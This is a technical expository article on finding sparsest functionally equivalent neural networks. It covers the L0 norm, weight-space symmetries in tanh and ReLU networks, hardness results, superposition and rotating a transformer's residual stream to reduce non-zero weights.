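# Sparsest Equivalent Networks: The L0 Norm of Weights, Memory and Interpretability

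## What the L0 norm counts and when two networks are equivalent

An artificial neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. The computation runs in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant to every result, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function at the end. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) computes

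$$f_\theta(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which are all the entries of the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ together with the added constants, or biases, $b_1$ and $b_2$. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, computing a measure of its error (the loss), and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

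Many weight configurations encode the same function (*A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, 2026), and some of them contain far more zeros than others. A zero weight needs no multiplication, and a person studying the network can ignore that connection. These are reasons to look for a configuration that computes a given function with as few non-zero weights as possible.

### Counting non-zero weights

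The L0 norm of a list of weights is the number of entries that are not zero:

$$\|\theta\|_0 = \sum_j \mathbb{I}[\theta_j \neq 0],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The list (0.7, 0, −3, 0, 0.0001) has an L0 norm of 3. Size plays no part, so the 0.0001 counts as much as the −3. Strictly speaking this is not a norm at all, since doubling every weight would double a true norm and leaves the count where it was. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (2017), which adds the count to the training loss as a penalty, points out a related property: the penalty does nothing to shrink the weights that stay.

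Given a network with weights $\theta$, the problem is then

$$\min_{\theta'} \|\theta'\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\theta'}(x) = f_\theta(x) \ \text{ for every input } x .$$

A solution is a sparsest equivalent network. One always exists because the starting weights satisfy the constraint and the number of nonzero weights is a non-negative integer. It never has more nonzero weights than the starting network, but it may have the same number. Several solutions can also tie. For example, renumbering the hidden units changes neither the function nor the count.

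The minimum number of non-zero weights depends on which architectures $\theta'$ may come from. For example, suppose a single linear layer has ten inputs, ten outputs and a weight matrix of all ones. No other matrix computes the same function, so the minimum within that architecture is 100. If the network may also have a middle unit that adds up the ten inputs and passes the sum to all ten outputs, 20 non-zero weights are enough. Calling a network the sparsest therefore means little without stating the family of architectures considered.

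### A channel turned by 45 degrees

The smallest interesting case has two signals, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that pass through a two-dimensional linear channel. One matrix writes the signals into the channel, and another reads them out. If both are the identity matrix, each signal gets its own coordinate and comes out unchanged. Each matrix has two ones and two zeros, so the network has 4 non-zero weights.

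Now rotate the channel by 45 degrees. The write matrix becomes $Q$ and the read matrix becomes its transpose $Q^\top$, which undoes the rotation:

$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^\top Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the input signals are (1, 0), the channel holds (0.707, 0.707). The first output is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, as before. The outputs are also unchanged for any other input, so the network computes the same function. But all eight entries of the two matrices are now non-zero, so the L0 norm has doubled from 4 to 8.

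Four is also the minimum for this architecture. The read matrix times the write matrix has to equal the identity, so both matrices must be invertible, and an invertible 2×2 matrix has at least one non-zero entry in each row. In a channel with $d$ coordinates, the identity version has $2d$ non-zero weights and a typical rotated version has $2d^2$, so for a thousand signals the counts are two thousand and two million.

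Nothing in ordinary training favors the sparse version. The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so changing the weights without changing the function leaves the loss constant, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) derives for the networks behind language models. Weight decay, a common extra penalty on the sum of the squared weights, does not favor the sparse version here either, because the squares sum to 4 for both four weights of 1 and eight weights of ±0.707.

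The path that training takes does not distinguish the two versions either. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) discusses a linear network of this shape, with two 2×2 matrices, under idealised training in infinitely small steps. Three quantities computed from the weights keep their starting values throughout training, whatever the data, which restricts where training can end up. All three are zero for both the identity version and the rotated version, so the restriction does not separate them. Training is also unlikely to reach the sparse version by chance, because only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees leave any zeros in the matrices.

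### Same everywhere, nearly the same, and the same on the training data

The minimisation problem requires functional equivalence, which means that the two networks give identical outputs on every possible input. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, uses this definition and groups all the weight settings that share a function into one equivalence class. This requirement is severe because it covers nonsensical inputs that nobody will ever supply. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, note that definitions in the literature differ in what has to stay fixed and over which inputs, and adopt this one as the strictest.

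How much room it leaves depends on the network. The linear channel has a circle of equivalent versions. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Farrugia-Roberts recounts a classical result that almost every weight setting has only finitely many equivalents of the same width, produced by swapping hidden units or flipping signs. None of these has fewer non-zero weights. The exceptions are settings with redundant units, such as two units with identical incoming weights, and they form a vanishingly small part of all settings. But training does not pick settings at random, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that it may favour the redundant ones more than their rarity suggests.

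Functional equivalence also constrains only the outputs. Theiss and colleagues compared networks with more hidden units than their function needs. They measured which inputs produce similar hidden activity, and found that the results could be nearly uncorrelated between two networks with exactly the same function. Replacing a network with its sparsest equivalent can thus change a great deal inside it, which can both help and hinder anyone hoping to learn about the original by studying the replacement.

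A weaker demand is approximate equivalence, where the outputs may differ by at most a stated error $\varepsilon$ over a stated set of inputs $K$:

$$\|f_{\theta'}(x) - f_\theta(x)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in K .$$

If the channel had turned by 0.001 radians instead of 45 degrees, it would still have eight non-zero weights, four close to 1 and four of size 0.001. Setting the small ones to zero leaves four weights and shrinks the output by about one part in a million. The difference would be unnoticeable in practice, but the two networks are not functionally equivalent.

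For large networks, researchers often use a still looser test and check only the average loss. Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) rewrote a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights as roughly 331 million direct connections between its components. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the usual unit for a language model's prediction error), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Even a small average increase can hide large changes on rare inputs. The 30% of connections that remain also still number about 99 million, about 34 times the number of weights in the original model.

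Equal loss does not guarantee similar outputs. Nguyen and Montúfar state that a change that preserves the function always preserves the loss, but the converse does not hold. For example, if the correct output is always 0 and the loss is squared error, a network that always outputs 1 has the same loss as one that always outputs −1.

The loosest common requirement covers only the training examples: an interpolating network fits every one of them exactly and may do anything elsewhere. For example, if three data points lie on a straight line, the line fits them, and so does the same line with a bump between the second and third points, which takes three more ReLU units. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, show two networks that interpolate the same two-dimensional dataset, one with 5 non-zero input weights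 and biases and the other with 16. They look for the sparsest interpolating network with one hidden layer and prove that it needs no more active hidden units than there are data points. Their problem starts from a dataset rather than an original network, so there is no function to preserve between the data points.

An exact equivalent of a network also approximates it within every tolerance and agrees with it on the training data. For the same family of architectures, the smallest number of nonzero weights under exact equivalence is therefore at least as large as under either of these weaker conditions. It may be larger, so matching a network on its training set with 1% of the weights does not show that an exact equivalent of that size exists.

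### Zeros in the weights and zeros in the activity

Sparsity in this field can also refer to activations, which the L0 norm of the weights does not count. A unit's activation is the number it produces on a particular input. Activation sparsity means that only a few units are active (non-zero) on any one input. The set of active units changes from input to input, while the weights stay the same.

A network can have sparse weights without sparse activations, or sparse activations without sparse weights. The identity channel has as few non-zero weights as possible, yet both of its coordinates are active on the input (3, 1). A layer with no zero weights can still have mostly inactive units if its biases are strongly negative and a ReLU follows. Mixture-of-experts models send each input through only some of their parts, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram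 and colleagues, 2025) classes them as dense because almost all their weights are non-zero. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They constrain activations separately and much more mildly, allowing 1 in 4 to be non-zero.

A short post from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, adds an intermediate notion, circuit sparsity, which means that most features (the properties of the input that a network represents) have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity implies circuit sparsity if we treat the network's individual units as the features. This condition matters because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

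### Transformers, circuits and superposition

Most of the evidence on sparse weights and interpretability comes from transformers, the type of network used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately with a hidden layer of neurons. Finally, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token.

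The residual stream is the vector at each position that all these layers share. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. The stream is a larger version of the two-dimensional channel above, so rotating every matrix that touches it likewise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Layer normalisation, a common component, complicates this because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats one direction as special, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

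The symmetry holds in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a transformer with a normalisation step that does not depend on direction, then applied a random rotation to all its matrices. This barely changed the loss of about 3.02 nats. They also found evidence that training does not treat all rotated versions alike. In a transformer with 200 million weights, a few coordinates of the residual stream had far larger values than the rest, which should not happen if all directions are equivalent. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales each weight's step by that weight's own history.

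Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested whether Adam favours some coordinates over others. They trained the same 12-million-weight model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps do not depend on the choice of coordinates. They then measured the excess kurtosis of the activations, which is zero for a bell curve and large when a few extreme values dominate. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent, so Adam does favour some coordinates. But a few very large activations do not mean that most of the network's weights are zero, and nothing in Adam's update rule favours zero weights.

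Pruning means setting some weights to zero or removing whole units, and a mask records which ones stay. Pruning alone cannot find every sparse equivalent. In the channel rotated by 45 degrees, all eight weights have the same magnitude, so there is no small one to drop, and deleting any of them changes the function. For example, without the top-left entry of the write matrix, the input (1, 0) comes out as (0.5, 0.5). One has to rotate the channel back before pruning it.

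Researchers also prune to isolate a circuit, a small set of units and connections that is enough to reproduce one behaviour of the network. In the work of Gao and colleagues, each connection in a circuit is a single non-zero weight. Their simplest possible MLP circuit has two connections, because its one neuron reads from one coordinate of the residual stream and writes to one coordinate.

To test whether a unit matters, researchers ablate it. Zero ablation replaces its activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average. If a neuron's activation stays around 5, later layers will have adapted to a value near 5, so setting it to zero disturbs them even if the neuron carries no information. Mean ablation removes only the variation. Researchers can use it to check whether a circuit is sufficient, by ablating everything else and seeing whether the behaviour survives, and whether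 it is necessary, by ablating the circuit and seeing whether the behaviour fails. Faithfulness, the extent to which the circuit works the way the full network does, is harder to establish, and Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of it.

In superposition, a network is hypothesised to store more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks trained on artificial data. When the input features were rarely active, a two-dimensional layer stored five of them, arranged as a pentagon.

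*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that one can check by hand. It stores two on-off signals in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, then recovers the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This works unless both signals are on at once, because then they cancel. If each signal is independently on 5% of the time, that happens on one input in 400.

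Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to show why the 45-degree channel does not count as superposition, even though each of its coordinates also responds to both signals. The two signals are still at right angles, so rotating back separates them perfectly. In superposition, there are more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap and no rotation can separate them.

The difference matters for finding sparse equivalents because density that comes from a rotation can be removed without changing the function or the architecture, while density that comes from superposition may not be. Elhage, Hume and colleagues conjecture that real networks are noisy imitations of much larger, very sparse ones, though they say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over. If the conjecture is right, the untangled version of a trained network would need a larger architecture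 and would match the original only approximately.

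## Which changes to the weights keep the function, and which lower the count

Rotating a linear channel keeps its function and can change its number of non-zero weights enormously. Nonlinear hidden units allow much less freedom. To see how much, write a network with one hidden layer as a sum with one term for each of its $h$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} v_i\,\sigma(u_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

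Unit $i$ has incoming weights $u_i$, a bias $c_i$ and outgoing weights $v_i$, and $d$ is the output bias.

### Swaps, sign flips and rescalings

The order of the terms in a sum does not matter, so two hidden units can trade places and take all their weights with them:

$$(u_i, c_i, v_i) \leftrightarrow (u_j, c_j, v_j).$$

The network then holds the same numbers in different positions, and the L0 norm stays the same.

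The tanh function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, has the property that $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. In a tanh network one can therefore flip the sign of every weight attached to a unit:

$$v \tanh(u \cdot x + c) = (-v) \tanh(-u \cdot x - c).$$

ReLU lacks this property, but it allows rescaling by any positive number $\lambda$:

$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x + c) = \frac{v}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda u \cdot x + \lambda c).$$

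Swaps and rescalings don't change the L0 norm, because a non-zero number stays non-zero under both. They keep the function in every hidden layer of a deep ReLU network, as Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) describe in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) extends them to convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights across an image, and to residual blocks, which add their input to their output.

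Rescaling does affect pruning by size. If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, rescaling with $\lambda = 1000$ changes them to 1000 and 0.001. A rule that deletes the smallest weights would then cut the outgoing weight, although rescaling changed neither the function nor the unit's importance.

### Deleting and merging units

Other changes remove a whole unit. If a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, it contributes nothing, and one can delete it. If its incoming weights are all zero, it adds the constant $v_i\,\sigma(c_i)$ on every input, so one can delete it after adding that constant to the output bias $d$. If two units have the same incoming weights and the same bias, they always produce the same activation, and one unit can do the work of both:

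$$v_i\,\sigma(u \cdot x + c) + v_j\,\sigma(u \cdot x + c) = (v_i + v_j)\,\sigma(u \cdot x + c).$$

In a tanh network, two units with opposite incoming weights and biases also merge, with outgoing weight $v_i - v_j$. In a ReLU network, two units merge if $(u_j, c_j) = \lambda (u_i, c_i)$ for some $\lambda > 0$, and the merged unit keeps $u_i$ and $c_i$ and has outgoing weight $v_i + \lambda v_j$. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, points out that the basic rules for zero, constant and matching units hold for almost any nonlinear function.

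These changes can all lower the L0 norm. Merging removes at least the incoming weights and bias of one unit. Absorbing a constant may make a zero output bias non-zero, but it also removes the deleted unit's weights, so the total never rises.

Here is an example with one input and four tanh units:

$$f(x) = 1 + 2\tanh(3x+1) - 5\tanh(-3x-1) + 4\tanh(0x+0.5) + 0\tanh(7x-2).$$

It has 11 non-zero weights. The last unit contributes nothing and can go. The one before it always outputs $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.462$, which adds about 1.848 whatever the input, so the output bias becomes 2.848. The second unit is the mirror image of the first, so $-5\tanh(-3x-1)$ equals $5\tanh(3x+1)$ and the two merge. What remains is

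$$f(x) \approx 2.848 + 7\tanh(3x+1),$$

with 4 non-zero weights. (The ≈ comes only from rounding the constant.) Pruning by size would not have found the merge, since neither unit has a small weight. And if the second unit's outgoing weight had been 2 instead of −5, the pair would have cancelled completely.

### Sussmann's theorem

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that tanh networks with one hidden layer have no other equivalences. Ho and Dinh (2021), in *Searching for Minimal Optimal Neural Networks*, state the result for networks with several inputs. It has two parts:

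- A network has the fewest hidden units possible for its function exactly when every unit has some non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero outgoing weight, and no two units have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite.
- Any two such minimal networks with the same function differ only by swaps and sign flips.

This is because no weighted sum of tanh curves is constant for every input unless two of the curves match or mirror each other. If two minimal networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh terms equal to zero, so each term from one network must pair with a term from the other.

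A minimal network with $h$ units has $h!$ orderings and $2^h$ choices of sign. For ten units, that makes about 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings. They all have the same L0 norm, so even exact minimisation among them cannot reduce the number of nonzero weights.

Widening the hidden layer cannot lower the count either. If a wider tanh network computes the same function, deleting and merging its redundant units turns it into the original network, up to swaps and sign flips, by Sussmann's theorem. None of these steps raises the count, so the wider network has at least as many non-zero weights as the original.

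The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a similar theorem for tanh networks with more layers. Under certain conditions, the function determines both the architecture and the weights, again up to swaps and sign flips. But the theorem compares only networks that meet these conditions, so a sparser equivalent that doesn't meet them might still exist.

A tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units is therefore already as sparse as any exact equivalent of that form. Lowering the count further requires a different kind of architecture or some error. If a network contains linear parts, rotating them is another option.

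### Compressing a redundant network exactly

*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm for finding and removing all redundant units in a tanh network with one hidden layer. It first removes every unit with zero incoming weights and adjusts the output bias to compensate. It then flips signs so that units whose incoming weights and biases differ only in sign become identical, sorts the units by incoming weight and bias, and merges those that match. Finally, it deletes any merged unit whose outgoing weights have cancelled to zero. Sorting takes the most time, so the running time grows as $h \log h$, only slightly faster than the number of units $h$.

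The algorithm is designed to find the fewest hidden units that can compute the function, a number Farrugia-Roberts calls the rank. Its output also has the fewest non-zero weights of any equivalent tanh network with one hidden layer, by the argument above about wider networks. The minimisation problem therefore has a fast and exact solution for this family of networks.

The equivalents of a network without redundancy are isolated points, so moving gradually from one to another changes the function on the way. Farrugia-Roberts proves in the paper on functional equivalence that when a network is redundant, a path of straight segments connects any two of its equivalents of the same width, and the function stays constant along that path.

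The construction uses a blank unit, one whose weights are all zero, as temporary storage. It first changes the blank unit's incoming weights and bias to match another unit's, which has no effect while the blank unit's outgoing weight is zero. It then gradually shifts the outgoing weight from the other unit to the blank one, and finally brings the other unit's incoming weights and bias to zero. Three such moves swap two units, with the blank one holding the first unit's weights in between. If the function needs no more than half the available units, many of these moves can happen at once, and seven straight segments are enough to connect any two equivalent networks.

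So a path of constant loss connects every redundant network to its sparsest form. But the loss does not steer training along this path, and a penalty on the L0 norm may not help either, because the number of non-zero weights can rise along the way. For example, when a unit with one input and one output moves into a blank unit, the two together go from 3 non-zero weights to 6 and then back to 3.

### Fewest units and fewest weights

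For tanh networks with one hidden layer, removing units and removing weights lead to the same place. This stops being true once the architecture can change, as with the ten-by-ten matrix of ones that an added middle unit made sparser. For a 4×4 matrix of ones, the same step is a factorisation:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\1\\1\\1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

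The right-hand side has 8 non-zero weights instead of 16, but one more unit, which is linear. Which version is better therefore depends on whether one is minimising weights or units.

The saving depends on which units the architecture allows. A single ReLU unit would output zero whenever the sum was negative. Two ReLU units can preserve the sum, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = s$, but they need 8 incoming and 8 outgoing weights, which brings the count back to 16. With $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, the direct version takes $n^2$ weights, a linear unit takes $2n$, and a pair of ReLU units takes $4n$, so the pair saves weights only when $n$ is at least 5. Most matrices can't be simplified this way, because a single middle unit is enough only if every row is a multiple of the same row.

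The distinction also affects training methods. Ho and Dinh study the adaptive group lasso, a penalty that groups all the weights of each hidden unit and pushes whole groups to zero. They assume that a minimal tanh network generated the data, with random noise added, and that the network in training has at least as many hidden units. They prove that the probability of the method recovering the right number of hidden units approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. Because the penalty depends on the overall length of each group, it does little to push individual weights to zero inside a unit that survives.

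### When a compressible network is only nearby

Exactly redundant weight settings are rare, but a network may be close to one. Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank of a network as the smallest rank one can reach by first moving every weight by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{prank}_\varepsilon(\theta) = \min\{\mathrm{rank}(\theta') : |\theta'_j - \theta_j| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } j\}.$$

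A simple method gives an upper bound. It goes through the units in order, adding each one to an existing group if its incoming weight and bias lie within $\varepsilon$ of the group's first member, and starting a new group otherwise. The method can miss the best answer. Suppose three units have incoming weight 5, outgoing weight 1 and biases 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The method puts the first two together and leaves the third alone, which makes two groups. But moving the first and third biases to 0.1 would merge all three units into one.

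Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most a given number is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. In the proof, each unit is a point in the plane whose coordinates are its incoming weight and bias. Merging nearby units then amounts to covering the points with as few squares of side $2\varepsilon$ as possible. For any logical formula, we can place points along a drawing of it so that a small enough cover exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding compressible neighbours would therefore also give a fast way to determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

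No polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP, which is still an open question. NP-completeness does not imply that the running time must grow exponentially.

Farrugia-Roberts also warns against reading too much into this worst-case result, since the proof builds artificial networks balanced exactly between several compressible neighbours. Clustering data points is also NP-complete, yet simple methods often do it well. There is some evidence that trained networks contain this sort of near-redundancy. Farrugia-Roberts cites Casper and colleagues (2021), who found in experiments that many units had weak or correlated outputs and could be removed or merged without much loss of performance.

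A more basic limitation is that the proximate rank measures distance between weights, so two networks that compute the same function can have different proximate ranks. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and one unit computes $0.2\tanh(0.2x)$, while a second unit has all its weights at zero. Changing each weight by 0.1 can turn this into $0.1\tanh(0.1x) - 0.1\tanh(0.1x)$, which is zero everywhere and needs no units. If the second unit instead has an incoming weight of 0.5, the network computes the same function, but changes of at most 0.1 cannot produce that cancellation and the proximate rank is 1. A network can also have a much smaller approximate equivalent whose weights are far from its own, so failing to find a compressible neighbour does not rule out such an equivalent.

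### What ReLU adds

ReLU networks have equivalences that tanh networks lack. For one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan proves that only one further source exists beyond swaps, rescalings, deletions and merges, namely the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$. It allows one to reverse the signs inside several units at once, provided that the linear terms this creates cancel. With a different output bias from the one Ramakrishnan uses, the paper's example becomes

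$$4 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2 - 1)$$
$$= \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2 + 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 1).$$

The three expressions inside the first line's units add up to −4, because the $x$ terms cancel. Reversing their signs therefore changes the function only by a constant, which here removes the output bias. The first version has 11 non-zero weights and the second has 10, although neither has a unit to delete or merge.

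Such coincidences are rare. Ramakrishnan proves that for almost all weight settings of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, only swaps and rescalings keep the function the same. But the coincidences are easy to overlook. Ramakrishnan's original example is a counterexample to a 2023 lemma by Grigsby and colleagues, since it meets all the lemma's conditions but contradicts its conclusion.

Larger savings are possible where ReLU units behave linearly. Every layer after the first receives non-negative inputs, because they come from earlier ReLUs. A unit with non-negative incoming weights and bias then never cuts anything off, and a group of such units acts as a linear channel. For example, two of them can pass on two non-negative signals unchanged using these matrices:

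$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&-1\\-1&1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1&1\\1&2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two matrices on the left have eight non-zero weights. Replacing both with the identity leaves four and gives the same outputs. The freedom to change the weights is narrower than in a truly linear channel, since the new incoming weights must also be non-negative, but it can still be large. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' results imply that if the layer has more than ten inputs and the next has more than ten outputs, ten such units typically have a 100-dimensional family of equivalents, even after setting rescalings aside.

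### Deep ReLU networks

With two hidden layers, further equivalences arise from the way one layer can conceal what another does. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe two kinds. Both require that every unit in the second hidden layer has a positive weight from one particular first-layer unit, no positive weight from any other, and no positive bias. One can then shift a bias from one layer to the next:

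$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)).$$

The outer unit is active only when $x_1 + 3$ exceeds 2, so the function is the same whether the first inner unit switches on at −3 or at −1. The version on the right has one fewer non-zero bias.

If the second hidden layer has only one unit, one can also reverse signs in the first layer:

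$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)).$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -2$, the left side is 1 − 0 = 1 and the right side is 3 − 2 = 1. The left version has 5 non-zero weights in its hidden layers and the right has 4. So a deep ReLU network, unlike a tanh network with one hidden layer, can have no redundant units and still not have the minimal L0 norm.

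For two hidden layers, where the first is no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that their list is complete for generic weights, meaning weights without special coincidences. They also bound the share of weight settings whose only equivalents come from swaps and rescalings. With ten units in each hidden layer and at least ten inputs, this share is between 99.0% and 99.5%. With two units in each layer, it is between 37.5% and 76.6%. These are shares of the volume of all possible settings, and a trained network is not a random draw from that volume. They still show that a typical dense ReLU network of this shape is not equivalent to a sparse one.

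Other architectures are less well understood. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that most ReLU architectures have at least some weight settings that the function determines up to swaps and rescalings, but not how common those settings are. Checking a deep network two layers at a time can also miss changes that keep the function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct a network with three hidden layers in which each neighbouring pair of layers allows only swaps and rescalings, but the whole network allows more. The first two layers produce outputs within a limited range, and over that range the third layer's ReLUs never set anything to zero. The third layer is therefore linear on the inputs it receives, which one can see only by following the signals from the start of the network.

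Equivalent ReLU networks can differ in depth. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) uses the identity $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \min\{1, 1-t\}$ to relate a network with two hidden layers to one with a single hidden layer. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x))$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ both return 0 when $x$ is below 0, $x$ when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Each has five non-zero weights. Changes to one layer at a time, such as swaps and rescalings, cannot turn a network into one of a different depth.

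Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time test of whether two ReLU networks are equivalent in their well-understood case, but show that the problem is coNP-hard for two hidden layers in general. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. They build on work by Froese and colleagues (2026), who use a ReLU network to encode the problem of whether a graph with coloured vertices contains $k$ vertices of different colours that are all linked to each other. For $k = 4$, the network's largest output is 10 if such a group exists and at most 9 if it does not. Subtracting 9.5 from the output and applying another ReLU gives a network that outputs zero on every input exactly when no such group exists.

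By the same construction, any method that always found the smallest possible L0 norm for ReLU networks with two hidden layers would also solve the graph puzzle. That minimum is 0 exactly when the network's function is zero everywhere, since setting every weight to zero gives that function, so finding the minimum also determines whether the function is zero.

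## Rewriting a trained transformer in a sparser form

The residual stream, a large part of a trained transformer, is easy to rewrite because we can rotate it like the two-signal channel, though there is probably no fast method that finds the sparsest equivalent of every deep network.

### Rotating the residual stream

Let $x$ be the stream vector at one position, with $D$ coordinates. An attention or MLP block normalises it, reads it through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a nonlinear operation $\sigma$, and adds the result back through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$:

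$$x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,N(x) + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $N$ is the normalisation step. In an attention block, $\sigma$ also mixes in information from other positions, but the argument still holds because the stream gets the same rotation at every position.

Now replace every stream vector $x$ by $Qx$, where $Q$ is orthogonal, and change the weights to compensate:

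$$W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to Q\,W_{\text{out}}, \qquad b_{\text{out}} \to Q\,b_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose for the moment that normalising a rotated vector gives the rotated version of the normalised vector, so $N(Qx) = Q\,N(x)$. The reading step then gives

$$W_{\text{in}}Q^\top N(Qx) = W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,N(x) = W_{\text{in}}N(x),$$

and $\sigma$ receives the same numbers as before. Its result $z$ enters the stream as $Qz$, and since $Qx + Qz = Q(x+z)$, the new stream vector is again a rotated copy of the old one. To complete the change, one multiplies the initial token vectors by $Q$ and the matrix that makes the final predictions by $Q^\top$ on the right. The model then gives the same predictions for every input. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for the whole transformer and call it computational invariance.

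The assumption about $N$ holds for RMSNorm, a common normalisation step that divides a vector by its length, up to a constant factor. A rotation preserves length, so $Qx/\|Qx\| = Q\,(x/\|x\|)$. But RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor, and this scaling does not commute with rotation. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and scale factors of 2 and 1 turn this into (1.2, 0.8). If we rotate by 45 degrees before the scaling and rotate back afterwards, we get (0.5, 0.9) instead. We can avoid this problem by first multiplying the scale factors into the columns of $W_{\text{in}}$, which removes them as separate weights and creates no new non-zero weights.

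LayerNorm, the older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which is the same as multiplying by

$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. Most rotations do not commute with $M$. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore move the subtraction into the layers before it, by replacing $W_{\text{out}}$ with $MW_{\text{out}}$ and doing the same to the token vectors. Everything in the stream then already averages to zero, so only RMSNorm remains to be done.

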